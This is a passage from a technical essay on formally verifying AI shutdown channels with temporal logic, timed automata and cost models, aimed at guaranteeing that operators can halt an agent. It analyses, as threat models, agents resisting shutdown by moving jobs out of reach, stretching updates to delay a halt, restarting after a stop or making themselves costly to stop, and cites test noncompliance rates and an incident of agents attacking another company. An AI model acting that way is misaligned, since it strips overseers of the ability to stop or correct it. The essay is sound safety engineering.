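Thorstad doubts that resistance to shutdown is as likely as the strict treatment suggests. He argues that the existing arguments for it need substantial further assumptions and evidence. He also finds that technical strategies for making agents accept shutdown have a high "safety tax", meaning they make agents perform worse. Whether that loss of performance is justified depends on how resistant agents are to shutdown.

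Perez cites three theorems by Thornley, which show that agents whose decisions meet seemingly modest conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Some properties that make an agent useful, such as patience, can strengthen this incentive.

The case for the strict check holds whoever is right about this, because an ordinary programming error can make an update hang and leave the operator as powerless as if the agent had stalled on purpose. The safety tax is a weaker objection here because it concerns strategies that change the agent itself, whereas an external halt and a time limit on updates would leave most of the agent's abilities intact. Forbidding the agent to move jobs between machines could limit it more.

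A middle course is to assume some good behaviour but state exactly what it is. In *Module Checking Revisited*, Kupferman and Vardi consider a machine that serves ham or cheese sandwiches. Whether it can always eventually serve ham depends on the customers, so it may help to know that the machine is in a vegetarian village. They therefore check the requirement only against environments that satisfy a stated assumption. This is equivalent to module checking the formula "assumption → requirement", so in general it is no harder than module checking.

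The same formula can mislead in an ordinary model checker. In the original example, with DETACHED, let the assumption be AG(request → AF stopped), which means that the agent halts after every press. This assumption is false in the open model because the agent may wait in PENDING. An implication with a false first half is true, so an ordinary model checker would report that "assumption → AG EF stopped" holds, even though the agent can move the job out of reach. Module checking evaluates the implication separately for each pruned tree. In one of these trees, the agent halts after every press but moves the job whenever it gets the chance. The assumption is true there and the requirement is false, so the check correctly fails.

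Software can also work out which assumptions would be enough. Anand and colleagues build them from three templates: the environment never takes a certain step, takes it only finitely often, or does not neglect a group of steps forever. In the original example, the first template could give the assumption that the agent never moves from WORK to DETACHED. The third could give two more, that an agent that is in UPDATE again and again also returns to RUN again and again, and that an agent in PENDING eventually halts. Under these three assumptions, the operator can enforce a stop from all five states where one is possible. For the general class of games they study, their algorithm's running time grows no faster than the fourth power of the number of states.

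They require the assumptions to meet three conditions:

- **Sufficient:** the operator can enforce a stop wherever one is possible with the agent's cooperation.
- **Implementable:** the agent can keep to the assumption whatever the operator does.
- **Permissive:** the assumption doesn't exclude any run that ends in a stop.

The second condition rules out assumptions such as "the agent eventually stops", which also gave an empty proof in Lamport's method. In the running example, no policy can guarantee a stop, because the operator may never press. A check limited to policies that satisfy the assumption therefore passes without examining any.

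Several different assumptions may be sufficient. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) measures an assumption by the number of steps it forbids and shows that there may be no unique smallest one. This is also true of the running example without DETACHED after the first repair, where the modeller can assume either that the agent never starts an update or that it never prolongs one. Each assumption forbids a single step and makes a stop enforceable from every reachable state, but the first leaves the agent without updates.

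It is better to choose by evidence than by the number of steps, and the evidence has to come from outside the model. Network permissions can support the assumption that the agent never moves the job, and an external timer can support the assumption that updates end. The assumption that the agent halts when told to is the weakest of the three because it depends on the agent's behaviour, and Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShutdownMod* that agents failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the setting. It is therefore the best assumption to replace with a mechanism that works without the agent.

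### What each party can see

The backward search assumes that the operator always knows the current state. This hardly matters in the running example, because the operator has only one button. But suppose that a job may be on either of two machines, each with its own button, and that pressing the wrong button locks the console. Some button works in each state, so the search counts both states as enforceable. But if the display doesn't show where the job is, the operator has no plan that works in both. Jamroga and Murano extend module checking to systems whose parts act under this kind of uncertainty.

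The agent may also lack information, which can help the operator. In *Module Checking Revisited*, Kupferman and Vardi require an environment to act the same way in situations that look the same to it. Suppose the operator can press during an update, the system queues the press until the update ends, and the agent cannot see the queue. Suppose also that there is good evidence that updates end when nobody has pressed. The agent cannot treat an update differently because a press is waiting, so updates must end then too. So an assumption about ordinary operation, which developers can observe every day, also covers shutdowns.

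This argument fails if the agent can infer the press from something else, such as the operator logging in. The check also takes longer in the worst case, because when the environment has incomplete information, the time for CTL grows exponentially with the size of the model as well as with the length of the formula.

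## Adding deadlines

The formula AG EF stopped sets no deadline. In the fully repaired version of the running example, the agent cannot move the job, must halt after a press and must finish every update. The operator can enforce a stop from every reachable state, but the model contains no durations, so this would be true even if an update took a hundred years.

### Counting steps

The simplest deadline limits the number of steps. Özkan and Würdemann (2021), in *Resilience of Well-structured Graph Transformation Systems*, study systems that cannot avoid every error and must therefore recover quickly. They require that whenever the system is in a BAD state, some path of at most k steps leads to a SAFE one:

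AG(BAD → (SAFE ∨ EX SAFE ∨ EX EX SAFE ∨ …)), with up to k copies of EX in the last term

For shutdown, SAFE is *stopped*, and BAD can cover every running state or only the dangerous ones. An ordinary CTL model checker can evaluate the formula, since a step limit is shorthand for a series of EX operators. Alur's thesis, *Techniques for Automatic Verification of Real-Time Systems*, makes the same point about RTCTL, a version of CTL in which every step takes one unit of time. In the repaired example, the backward search reaches WORK and UPDATE in round 3, so the formula is true for k = 3 and false for k = 2.

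Özkan and Würdemann call this the explicit resilience problem, because the modeller chooses k. Their bounded resilience problem is to decide whether any k works. Their algorithm searches backward from the SAFE states and checks after each round whether the set of states found so far contains every reachable BAD state. The first round in which it does gives the smallest k that works. If the set stops growing before that, no k works.

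In a finite model, AG EF stopped already guarantees that some k exists, because a shortest path to a stopped state never visits a state twice and so has fewer steps than the model has states. An infinite model may have no such k even when AG EF stopped holds. For example, the earlier agent that keeps copying itself satisfies AG EF stopped, but if the operator can halt only one copy per step, no fixed number of steps is enough for every number of copies.

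No algorithm solves either resilience problem for all infinite systems. Özkan and Würdemann prove that an algorithm exists for a class of systems in which a larger state can match every step of a smaller one. Their example is a supply chain in which SAFE means that a warehouse and two shops each have at least one item in stock. After any sale or accident, 17 steps are enough to restock all three. The theorem requires a SAFE condition that stays true when the state grows, such as "at least one item is in stock". It does not directly cover the copying agent, because "no copy is running" becomes false as soon as the agent adds a copy.

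### Adding clocks

Counting steps is a poor way to measure time when one step may represent a keystroke and another a 20-minute update. Timed automata, which Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced in the early 1990s, solve this by adding clocks to a finite transition system. All clocks advance at the same rate, and a step can reset them to zero (Bouyer, Fahrenberg and colleagues, *Model Checking Real-Time Systems*, 2018). A guard on a step specifies the clock values at which the system may take it. An invariant on a state limits how long the system may stay there. Bouyer and colleagues give the example of a computer mouse, where two presses less than 300 milliseconds apart count as a double click.

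The repaired running example needs only one clock, x, which every step resets. All the times are invented:

- In RUN, the operator's turn lasts exactly 1 minute, with or without a press.
- WORK takes no time. It now represents only the moment when the agent chooses between continuing and starting an update.
- In UPDATE, the invariant x ≤ 20 lets an update last anything up to 20 minutes.
- In PENDING, the halt takes exactly 2 minutes.

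Suppose also that harm becomes irreversible 10 minutes after a danger arises, so that the operator needs a halt within 10 minutes.

*Model-Checking in Dense Real-Time* (Alur, Courcoubetis and Dill, 1993) adds time limits to the operators of CTL. In the resulting logic, timed CTL, EF<5 p means that p is possible within 5 time units. With a deadline of 10 time units, the shutdown requirement becomes AG EF≤10 stopped. The paper also gives an algorithm for checking such formulas in continuous time, where a step may happen at any instant.

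The algorithm groups the infinitely many clock values into finitely many regions. Values in the same region allow the same steps, although the exact delays may differ. The number of regions depends on the largest number in the model. For a single clock with a limit of 20 minutes, Bouyer and colleagues give a bound of 84 regions, which rises to about 4.8 million if the same limit is measured in milliseconds. Practical tools merge many regions into larger zones, but it is still sensible to choose the coarsest unit that the deadline allows.

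### Models in which time stalls

A small mistake can stop time in a timed model. Suppose the developers cap updates at 7 minutes by changing the invariant to x ≤ 7, but overlook a guard that lets an update end only after 8 minutes. When x reaches 7, the update can neither continue nor end, so no time can pass. If a danger arose as the update began, the model never reaches the tenth minute of the danger, so a search for irreversible harm during updates finds none.

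In *How to stop time stopping*, Bowman and Gomez (2006) define a timelock as any state from which time cannot advance without limit. They warn that UPPAAL may confirm a safety property only because a timelock prevents the model from reaching the bad state. The real system cannot stop time, so it may still reach that state. The risk arises in practice, since Bowman and others found several timelocks by hand in a model of a protocol for synchronising sound with video.

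A timelock can also make deadline formulas pass. If the only paths that count are those on which time advances without limit, a timelock has none, so every claim about all paths is true there, including AF≤10 stopped. *Expressiveness Results for Timed Modal Mu-Calculi* (2023) makes this point for "until" formulas in general.

*Coarse abstractions make Zeno behaviours difficult to detect* (2011) defines a Zeno run as one with infinitely many steps in a finite total time. If WORK had a transition back to itself, the agent could make one instantaneous choice after another forever, and the operator's next turn would never come. If the analysis allowed this run, the agent would count as able to avoid any stop, although no real agent acts infinitely fast.

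In the running example, every loop passes through RUN and therefore takes at least a minute, which excludes Zeno runs. Bowman and Gomez build on Tripakis's quick check of this kind, which is applied to the loops of each component. A model that fails this check may still be sound. An exact test for timelocks is the timed formula AG EF=1 true, which requires that another unit of time can pass from every reachable state. This formula has the same form as the shutdown requirement, but it does not exclude every Zeno run. It would accept the extra step in WORK, because the agent could always leave. A modeller should therefore check both the formula and the loops before trusting any result about deadlines.

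### Best case and worst case

The table gives the time from when the system enters each state until it halts. The longest times assume that the operator presses stop at the first opportunity and the agent delays as much as it can.

| State | Fewest steps | Shortest time | Longest time, updates up to 20 minutes | Longest time, updates up to 7 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOPPED | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
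| PENDING | 1 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| RUN | 2 | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| UPDATE | 3 | 3 minutes | 23 minutes | 10 minutes |
| WORK | 3 | 3 minutes | 23 minutes | 10 minutes |

AG EF≤10 stopped is true in the original timed model. From UPDATE, one path ends the update immediately, then takes one minute for the press and two for the halt, so it reaches stopped in 3 minutes. But the agent decides how long the update lasts, and if the update lasts the full 20 minutes, the halt comes after 23 minutes, which is 13 minutes after the harm became irreversible.

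A bounded EF measures the best case, because it lets the agent's choices help the operator. A guarantee must bound the worst case over everything the agent may do. Replacing EF with AF is not the right correction, because AG AF≤10 stopped, like AG AF stopped, demands a halt that nobody asked for. One solution is to check whether the operator can enforce a halt within the limit, using a tool for timed games. Another is to add the operator's decision to the model. Let *wanted* be true from the moment the operator decides to stop the agent, and let the operator in the model then press at the first opportunity. The guarantee is

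AG(wanted → AF≤10 stopped)

This formula is false if updates can take up to 20 minutes. It becomes true if the developers cap updates at 7 minutes, since 7 + 1 + 2 = 10, which just meets the limit. If an external timer enforces the cap and fires two minutes late, the halt comes two minutes too late.

Akshay, Genest and colleagues (2020), in *Resilience of Timed Systems*, study whether a system recovers after this kind of timing fault, in which a step happens later than its guard allows. An example is whether a train service returns to its timetable after a late arrival. A system is K-∃-resilient if, after every such fault, at least one continuation returns to normal within K steps, and K-∀-resilient if every continuation does. They interpret K-∃-resilience as the existence of a controller that can guide the system back by choosing the right steps and times. For an AI agent, this interpretation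 is safe only if the operator makes those choices. If the agent makes them, K-∃-resilience guarantees no more than a bounded EF.

Akshay and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide K-∀-resilience for all timed automata, although an algorithm exists for K-∃-resilience. Their definition requires the recovered behaviour to match some fault-free run in both its actions and their timing. Checking whether a halt occurs within 10 minutes is much easier, so the result does not rule out checking worst-case deadlines for shutdown.

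### A race between the stop and the harm

A single fixed deadline doesn't suit every danger, because dangers develop at different speeds. An agent might empty a bank account in seconds but take weeks to corrupt a set of backups, so a 10-minute limit would be far too long for the first and needlessly short for the second. The modeller can instead represent how the harm develops and require the stop to happen before the harm is done.

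Let *danger* be true from the moment a danger arises until the harm becomes irreversible, and let *irreversible* be true from then on. The "some path" version of the race is

AG(danger → E[¬irreversible U stopped])

This has the same weakness as a bounded EF, because the path may include both a helpful agent and a slow harm. The version that holds whatever the agent does is

AG(danger → ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩[¬irreversible U stopped])

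Here ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩, from alternating-time temporal logic, means that the operator can make the formula in brackets true whatever the agent does. A checker can find the states where this holds by running the earlier search for enforceable stops, as long as it never adds an irreversible state to the set.

Suppose that harm now becomes irreversible after 5 to 10 minutes, depending on what the agent does, and that updates can last 7 minutes. The "some path" version is true, because a halt can come after 3 minutes. The stronger version is false, because the agent can delay the halt for 10 minutes and complete the harm in 5. If updates are capped at 2 minutes, the halt can still take 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 minutes, the same time as the fastest harm. A timed automaton allows either order when two steps can happen at the same instant, so the harm may still come first. The cap must therefore be shorter than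 2 minutes.

Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Technical-Report*, combine the race with a deadline. They consider vehicles in which a trusted controller takes over when the risk from an unverified controller, perhaps one based on machine learning, becomes too high. They classify the vehicle's state as *safer*, *safe*, *unsafe* or *bad*. Their requirement, time-bounded recoverability, is that the trusted controller returns the vehicle to *safer* within a set time without letting it enter *bad*, though it may pass through *unsafe* on the way. A requirement for an AI agent's stop channel could include the same allowance, because a controlled halt may briefly increase a risk, for example while the agent reverses a half-finished transaction.

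Nigam and Talcott's experiments also show how much a proof depends on the labels. In one scenario, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing, and its risk level depends on how much distance it has left beyond what it needs to brake. As the car slows down, the boundaries between the levels merge, which made recovery hard to prove. They therefore expanded the definition of *safer* to include any car moving very slowly or far from the crossing.

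The agent or an accident may also disrupt the stop more than once. Ban Kirigin, Comer and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report*, study whether a system can still reach its goal in time after n disruptions chosen by an adversary. For the planning problems they consider, each additional disruption raises the problem two levels in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that computer scientists believe get steadily harder. A developer may therefore have to settle for a proof that covers only one or two disruptions.

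### Probabilistic deadlines

Some delays are matters of chance, such as those on a busy network, and no fixed limit covers all of them. Probabilistic computation tree logic, PCTL, replaces "for all paths" with a minimum probability. If each step of the model represents one minute, the requirement could be

P≥1[G(wanted → P≥0.99[F≤10 stopped])]

This means that, with probability one, whenever the operator wants a stop, the chance of a halt within 10 minutes is at least 99%. The deadline makes the sizes of the probabilities matter, not only whether they are zero. Suppose an update is equally likely to take any whole number of minutes from 1 to 20. If the operator decides to stop the agent just as an update begins, the halt comes in time only if the update takes at most 7 minutes. The probability of that is 7/20, or 35%, which is well below the required 99%, so the formula is false.

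Logs of ordinary operation may not provide the evidence needed for these probabilities, because an agent that wanted to avoid shutdown could start its longest update when it noticed the operator logging in. Developers can reasonably assign probabilities to network delays and hardware faults, but they should not assign them to the agent's choices. Instead, they should require the 99% to hold whatever the agent chooses.

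### How long the halt lasts

A fast halt is of little use if the agent restarts a minute later. The strong definition of *stopped* excludes states in which a restart timer is running, but a modeller may prefer to state how long a halt must last. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, do this in signal temporal logic (STL), which describes measurements over time. Their resilience formula for a condition φ is

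¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ

A recovery requirement with deadlines says that φ must become true within time α and then stay true for at least time β. The check returns two numbers instead of a yes or no. The first is how much time was left before the deadline α when φ became true, and the second is how much longer than β it stayed true. Suppose an agent must halt within 10 minutes and stay halted for 60. If it halts after 3 minutes but a scheduled task restarts it 45 minutes later, the result is (7, −15), because it halted 7 minutes before the deadline and restarted 15 minutes too soon.

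Sometimes two results meet both requirements but neither is better overall, as with (2, 5) and (3, 3). Chen and colleagues then keep both, so that engineers can decide whether speed or duration matters more. But a result that meets both requirements, such as (1, 1), always ranks above one that misses a deadline, such as (−2, 3).

The resilience formula counts only the first recovery. A more common pattern, F[0,α] G[0,β) φ, accepts any recovery that begins by the deadline. An agent that halts after 3 minutes, restarts after 4 and halts for good after 9 satisfies the common pattern but not the resilience formula. The stricter formula is better for an off switch, because an agent that restarts itself after a stop has already escaped the operator's control once.

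Like LTL, STL cannot express that a stop remains possible, but it is suited to scoring the records of shutdown drills. A team could run the drill every month and check whether either score was getting worse.

*Resilience in labeled real-time automata* (Zhang, 2026) defines resilience for a simpler kind of timed automaton, with a single clock that resets at every step. A system is resilient if, after any fault, it returns to normal once enough events have occurred. The number of events can differ for each faulty run, and the total time has no limit, so the definition provides no deadline.

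Zhang also requires that an observer be unable to tell that the fault happened. This makes sense for a system that must hide its weaknesses from an attacker, but an operator needs to know about faults. Under this definition, disconnecting a stop button for an hour and then restoring it without a trace could count as resilience. Zhang acknowledges that the definition is in a sense opposed to diagnosability, the property that observers can eventually detect every fault. A specification for a stop channel should require diagnosability instead.

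### From the first sign of danger to the halt

The calculations so far start when the operator decides to stop the agent, but the harm may have started earlier. The total reaction time has four parts:

- **Detection:** the time until someone, or a monitoring program, notices the danger.
- **Decision:** the time until a person with the authority to stop the agent decides to do so.
- **Transmission:** the time until the command reaches everything it must stop, including any wait for a disconnected button.
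- **Halting:** the time until the agent and all its jobs are at rest.

In the running example, with updates capped at 7 minutes, an update, transmission and halting can together take all 10 minutes. Suppose a monitor checks the agent every 2 minutes and the operator needs 3 minutes to decide. In the worst case, the danger arises just after a check, and the agent starts an update just as the operator is ready to press. The total is then 2 + 3 + 7 + 1 + 2 = 15 minutes. To meet the 10-minute deadline, the developers would have to cap updates at 2 minutes or shorten another part of the chain.

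Besides saving time, more frequent checks can keep the monitor from missing a dangerous state that comes and goes between two checks. Nigam and Talcott require the interval between checks to be short enough to guarantee this. A shorter interval needs more computing power, so they also define weaker requirements that are easier to prove. One of these allows the risk to move back and forth between neighbouring levels unnoticed, but not to jump by two levels.

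People may take much longer to act than the machinery does. In the escalator accident near Boston, the first call for help came only after about twenty minutes. A model that included only the time from the button to the motor would have omitted nearly all the delay.

Two AI cases from 2026 have dates that allow a rough comparison. In one, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The order came on 12 June, three days after the company had released one of them, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Perez cites an Axios headline according to which Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. In that time the company had to work out how to comply and withdraw the models. Global access to Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

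In the other case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If an operator at OpenAI had needed to know the source before pressing a stop button, detection alone would have taken at least four days, and a faster button would have made almost no difference. Hugging Face could act sooner because it only needed to know that someone was attacking its systems. A model of the stop channel should therefore represent separately what each party can observe and which part of the agent's activity that party can halt.

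## Adding the cost of stopping

The fully repaired running example would pass the enforceability check even if each halt cost the company a billion dollars, because the model doesn't include the cost of stopping. The stop button would work, but the operator could hardly ever justify pressing it.

The modeller gives every step a cost of zero or more, and the cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its steps. The limit on EF, which was a number of minutes in the last section, can now be an amount of money. EF≤B stopped is true in a state if some path from that state to a halt costs at most B, and the requirement becomes AG EF≤B stopped.

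### An agent that becomes expensive to stop

Suppose an agent orders parts for a group of small factories (all figures are invented). On day 0 nobody relies on it, so stopping it costs nothing. Each day the factories hand over more of their own ordering, and the cost of a sudden stop grows by $10,000. On day 40 they have handed over all of it, and the cost stays at $400,000. The operator can press the stop button on any day, and it always works. The company has decided that a stop should never cost more than $200,000.

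| Day | Loss from stopping that day | EF stopped | EF≤$200,000 stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | true | true |
| 10 | $100,000 | true | true |
| 20 | $200,000 | true | true |
| 21 | $210,000 | true | false |
| 40 and later | $400,000 | true | false |

AG EF stopped is true throughout. AG EF≤$200,000 stopped is false even on day 0, because the system can reach day 21, when stopping costs more than $200,000. This is so even though nobody has touched the button and the agent has only done its job. An agent that wanted to avoid shutdown could protect itself about as well by becoming indispensable as by moving to another machine, and checking AG EF stopped would not reveal that it had become indispensable.

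The company could add a phased handover, in which temporary staff take back the ordering. Each day of the handover costs $4,000 and lowers the loss from stopping by $10,000. From day 40, a complete handover costs $160,000 and stopping afterward costs nothing. The total is within the $200,000 limit, so AG EF≤$200,000 stopped becomes true.

But that path takes 40 days. If the operator needs a halt within a week, seven days of handover cost $28,000 and the stop then costs another $330,000. From day 40, an immediate stop meets a one-week deadline and a slow stop meets the budget, so the model satisfies each limit separately, but no single path meets both. A specification that needs both limits must therefore put them inside the same EF.

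### Computing the cheapest stop

For a finite model without clocks, checking the budget takes little extra computation. *Efficient timed model checking for discrete-time systems* (Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen, 2006) studies models in which each step has a whole-number duration, which can also represent a cost. To check EF≤c, its algorithm finds the shortest path from each state to the goal and compares the path's length with c. Checking formulas that nest such limits, including AG EF≤B stopped, takes time at most proportional to the square of the model's size.

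A step may also have a range of durations, and the algorithm then uses the smallest. For costs, this creates the same best-case bias that a bounded EF has for deadlines. If a halt costs anywhere from $5,000 to $300,000, depending on how the agent has left its accounts, the check counts it as $5,000. The modeller should enter the highest figure unless the operator controls which one applies.

Jensen, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Model-Checking of Weighted CTL with Upper-Bound Constraints*, built a tool for models with costs on their steps. It starts from the state being checked and explores only as much of the model as it needs, so it is often about ten times faster when the property holds. Its logic doesn't include AG, so a modeller would have to check EF≤B stopped separately for each reachable state.

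### Priced timed automata

Some costs grow over time rather than at individual steps. Priced timed automata, also called weighted timed automata, add such costs to a model with clocks. Each state has a rate at which the cost grows while the system stays there, and each step may add a fixed cost.

*Model Checking One-clock Priced Timed Automata* (Bouyer, Larsen and Markey, 2008) gives the example of a machine that keeps breaking down. The cost grows by 3 per unit of time while the machine waits for repair, then by 2 during a cheap repair or 4 during an expensive one. The paper expresses the claim that someone can always repair a problem for at most 47 as AG(Problem → EF≤47 OK), which has the same form as the shutdown requirement. In the worst case the repair costs 56.

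The cost in such a model is only a running total. A guard can test a clock but not the cost, so the cost never affects what the system does next. Prices are also constants, so in the parts example, where the price of a stop varies by day, the modeller would have to make the level of dependence part of the state.

*Weighted Timed Automata* (Bouyer, 2006) surveys what algorithms can decide about these models. Finding the least cost of reaching a given state is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether the system can reach that state at all. Checking CTL with cost limits is much harder. Bouyer, Larsen and Markey prove that it is PSPACE-complete even with one clock. With three or more clocks it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every model and formula.

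*Improved Undecidability Results on Weighted Timed Automata* (Bouyer, Brihaye and Markey, 2006) proves the three-clock result by using the clocks to imitate the counters of a simple computer. The proof tests whether a cost is exactly 1 by combining EF≤1 with EF≥1. The formula AG EF≤B stopped sets only an upper limit on cost, so the proof does not rule out an algorithm for checking that formula alone. A modeller can also avoid undecidability by measuring time in whole minutes or days, because the logic is decidable when time is discrete.

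These results concern the lowest-cost path, which may depend on the agent's help. A small game in Bouyer's survey shows how much that help can reduce the cost. A controller has 2 units of time to reach a goal. It can wait at a cost of 5 per unit and then hand over to an opponent, who chooses one of two routes for the remaining time. One route costs 10 per unit plus a fixed 1, and the other costs 1 per unit plus a fixed 7. If the opponent helps, the controller hands over at once and the total is 9. If the opponent is hostile, the controller does best to wait 4/3 units, which makes the total 14⅓ on either route. EF≤10 goal is therefore true, but the controller cannot guarantee reaching the goal for 10 or less.

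A stop channel needs a guaranteed limit on the cost of stopping. According to *Approximating the Value of Time-Bounded Weighted Timed Games* (2026), an algorithm can decide whether a player can enforce a goal within a given cost when the game has one clock. Guilmant, Ouaknine and Vialard recently proved that no algorithm can do so for all games with two clocks, even if the length of the game is limited. Researchers have therefore turned to approximating the cost. That would be good enough for most stop channels, since their budgets can't be estimated exactly either.

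### Three costs with separate limits

A limit on total cost can permit a stop that does too much damage. Suppose that cutting an agent off mid-job costs $40,000 in lost service and $150,000 in damage, while a controlled halt costs $120,000 in lost service and $10,000 in damage. A total budget of $200,000 permits both. If the company can tolerate only $50,000 of damage, it needs a separate limit on damage, which only the controlled halt meets. A stop channel needs at least three costs with separate limits. Fränzle, Shirmohammadi and colleagues (2018) prove in *Costs and Rewards in Priced Timed Automata* that deciding whether some path to a goal keeps several costs within their separate limits is PSPACE-complete.

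**Lost service** is easy to leave out by mistake, because EF≤B adds up costs only until the system reaches a stopped state, and most of the lost service comes afterwards. The modeller can add the expected loss to the cost of the step that enters STOPPED, but this requires estimating how long the outage will last, which depends on the conditions for restarting. A method of bypassing the safeguards on Anthropic's two models prompted the US government's order of June 2026. Anthropic restored access in stages, and only after training a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block that method. Perez notes that current rules for stopping AI almost entirely neglect conditions for restarting.

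**Damage done by the stop** depends on the path the system takes to shutdown. A chemical plant must shut down in sequence, so its model should assign high damage to the step from full operation straight to a power cut and low damage to the steps that cool the plant first. The path with the least total damage is then the shutdown sequence that the operators should follow. Even a model of an escalator needs this variable, because a sudden stop can injure riders.

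**The cost to the person who presses the stop button** may decide whether anyone presses it. A night-shift engineer who would lose a $20,000 bonus for halting production may hesitate even when the halt would save the company $2 million. Adding the two figures would hide this problem, because the engineer bears the loss and the company gets the savings. The remedy is also different, since the company has to change its rules, for example by protecting anyone who stops the agent in good faith. Removing this cost does not guarantee that someone will press the button, though. In the escalator accident near Boston, nobody needed permission to use it.

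### Limiting how fast dependence grows

A budget gives no warning before the cost exceeds it, whereas a limit on growth does. Let C be the least cost of stopping from the present state, and suppose that each step of the model takes one day. The requirement that C rise by at most r per day is

AG(EF≤c stopped → AX EF≤c+r stopped), for every amount c

In words, if the operator can stop the agent for c today, they can stop it for at most c + r tomorrow. With r = $5,000, the parts example violates this condition on the first day, because the cost rises by $10,000. The phased handover fixes this too, because each day of dependence then adds only $4,000 to the cost of the cheapest stop.

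The operator can use the limit on C's daily rise to decide how often to review C. If C can rise by $10,000 a day and someone reviews it every seven days, the company must act as soon as a review finds C above $130,000, because C could otherwise pass $200,000 before the next review. Even a slow rise can eventually exceed any budget, so the specification must limit both C and its daily rise.

Much of this growth comes from changes that neither the agent nor its operator makes. Customers cancel their old suppliers, and staff forget how to do the work by hand. The model must include steps for these changes. The company could slow them by capping the share of orders that the agent handles, or by having each factory place its own orders one week in every month.

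A checker can compute the smallest budget that the system satisfies, which is the highest value of C in any reachable state, but it cannot supply B. In the parts example, the smallest budget is $400,000 without the handover and $160,000 with it. Whether either figure is acceptable depends on what harm a stop might prevent and on whose losses count. If the company ignores the factories' losses, the agent will look cheap to stop.

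One figure may also be too crude, because people will pay more to prevent a disaster than to prevent a billing error. The modeller can set a budget for each case:

AG(severe → EF≤$2,000,000 stopped) ∧ AG(¬severe → EF≤$200,000 stopped)

### An agent that does nothing

An agent that refuses every order satisfies AG EF≤B stopped for any budget B, including zero, because nobody comes to depend on it and so it never becomes expensive to stop. An agent that works for 20 days and then shuts itself down for good also satisfies the formula if the budget is $200,000. A developer who selected agents by this formula alone would favour useless ones.

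The budget therefore needs to be paired with a task requirement, such as AG(order → AF(filled ∨ stopped)), so that every order must lead to either a delivery or a stop. The label *order* must be true whenever a factory submits an order, whether or not the agent accepts it. Otherwise, the agent could satisfy the formula by refusing orders. It also cannot satisfy the formula by shutting itself down, because *stopped* counts only halts that follow a valid command from the operator.

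The two requirements may conflict. Suppose the agent is worth building only if it can provide 30 days of full service. Without the handover, a stop on day 30 costs $300,000, so no agent can meet both the task requirement and the budget. The handover reduces that cost to $120,000. The developers can learn from this conflict that they need a fallback rather than a better stop button.

Sometimes one run must both do a minimum amount of work and stay within a maximum cost. Fränzle and colleagues prove that whether such a run exists is undecidable for priced timed automata in general, but decidable if the model tracks at most three quantities. An upper and a lower limit on the same quantity can together fix its exact value, and with enough exact values, a model can encode whole-number equations that no algorithm can solve in general. An approximate version of the problem is decidable for any number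 of quantities. It may give no definite answer if every successful run meets the limits by less than a chosen margin, but this matters little when the limits are themselves estimates.

### Whether cost belongs in the specification

One objection is that cost belongs in the decision to stop, not in the specification of the stop channel. The operator will know what harm threatens and what a halt would interrupt, while the modeller can only guess. If a channel works every time, it seems odd to fail it because customers have come to depend on the agent.

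Operating systems already separate the ability to stop a process from the cost of stopping it. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, observes that for an ordinary computer process, termination is "simply an event, never a decision to be weighed". Foster counts this among the gaps that become important once programs pursue goals, but for an off switch it is an advantage. The system kills a process without calculating what the process is worth, so a process can't protect itself by being valuable. If a stop channel refused any press that would cost more than B, an agent could block it by raising the cost, or just the estimate of the cost.

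The agent should not weigh the cost of stopping when it receives a shutdown command. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of rewards and penalties cannot express the rule that an agent must never disobey such a command. The penalty for disobeying would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task, so the designer must instead give the command absolute priority over every other objective.

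These arguments are convincing about who should weigh the cost of stopping, but they do not reduce it. An operator deciding whether to stop the system can choose only among the stops that already exist. If all of them cost more than the harm they would prevent, the channel gives the operator no control. A handover procedure or a narrower kind of stop takes time to build. Benavoli and colleagues' solution requires that "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state".

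It is better to check two requirements separately. The first covers the stop channel and requires that the operator can enforce a halt from every reachable state, whatever the cost. The second covers the whole deployment and requires that the cost of stopping stays within a budget. If only the second fails, the developers should leave the stop channel as it is and reduce the deployment's reliance on the agent.

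The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 illustrates the difference. The stop worked, but the company could not cut off foreign nationals alone, so it disrupted far more users than the order required. Those who lost access included the cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers who had been using Claude Mythos 5, the more restricted of the two models. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow, that other public models had comparable abilities and that nobody had shown any harm. Whoever was right about the danger, a way to suspend access by nationality would have made obeying the order much less disruptive.

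Cost explains only some failures to stop an AI system. Perez analysed 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, he attributes the failure to a lack of legal authority or technical capacity. In cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone usually had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to use it.

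## Testing whether the stop works when it is needed

AG EF stopped gives every reachable state the same weight, but an operator needs the stop only when something is going wrong. A stop channel that works through months of routine and fails in the one dangerous hour can satisfy the formula. A better requirement singles out the dangerous states:

AG(danger → a safe halt is enforceable before harm)

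The modeller has to decide exactly when this applies. In the race between stop and harm, *danger* stayed true until the harm became irreversible. With that label, the formula fails in any system where a danger can lead to harm and a halt takes time, because an operator who waits until the last second is always too late. It is enough if an operator who acts as soon as the danger arises can halt the agent in time. So let *onset* be true only in the state where a danger begins. The formula becomes

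AG(onset → ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩[¬harm U stopped])

Neither this formula nor AG EF stopped implies the other. If the modeller regards none of the six states in the original running example as dangerous, the conditional formula is true even though the agent can move its job to DETACHED, where nobody can stop it. A specification should therefore keep AG EF stopped as well, to cover dangers the modeller did not foresee. EF onset is also worth checking, because the conditional formula is trivially true in a model where no danger can arise.

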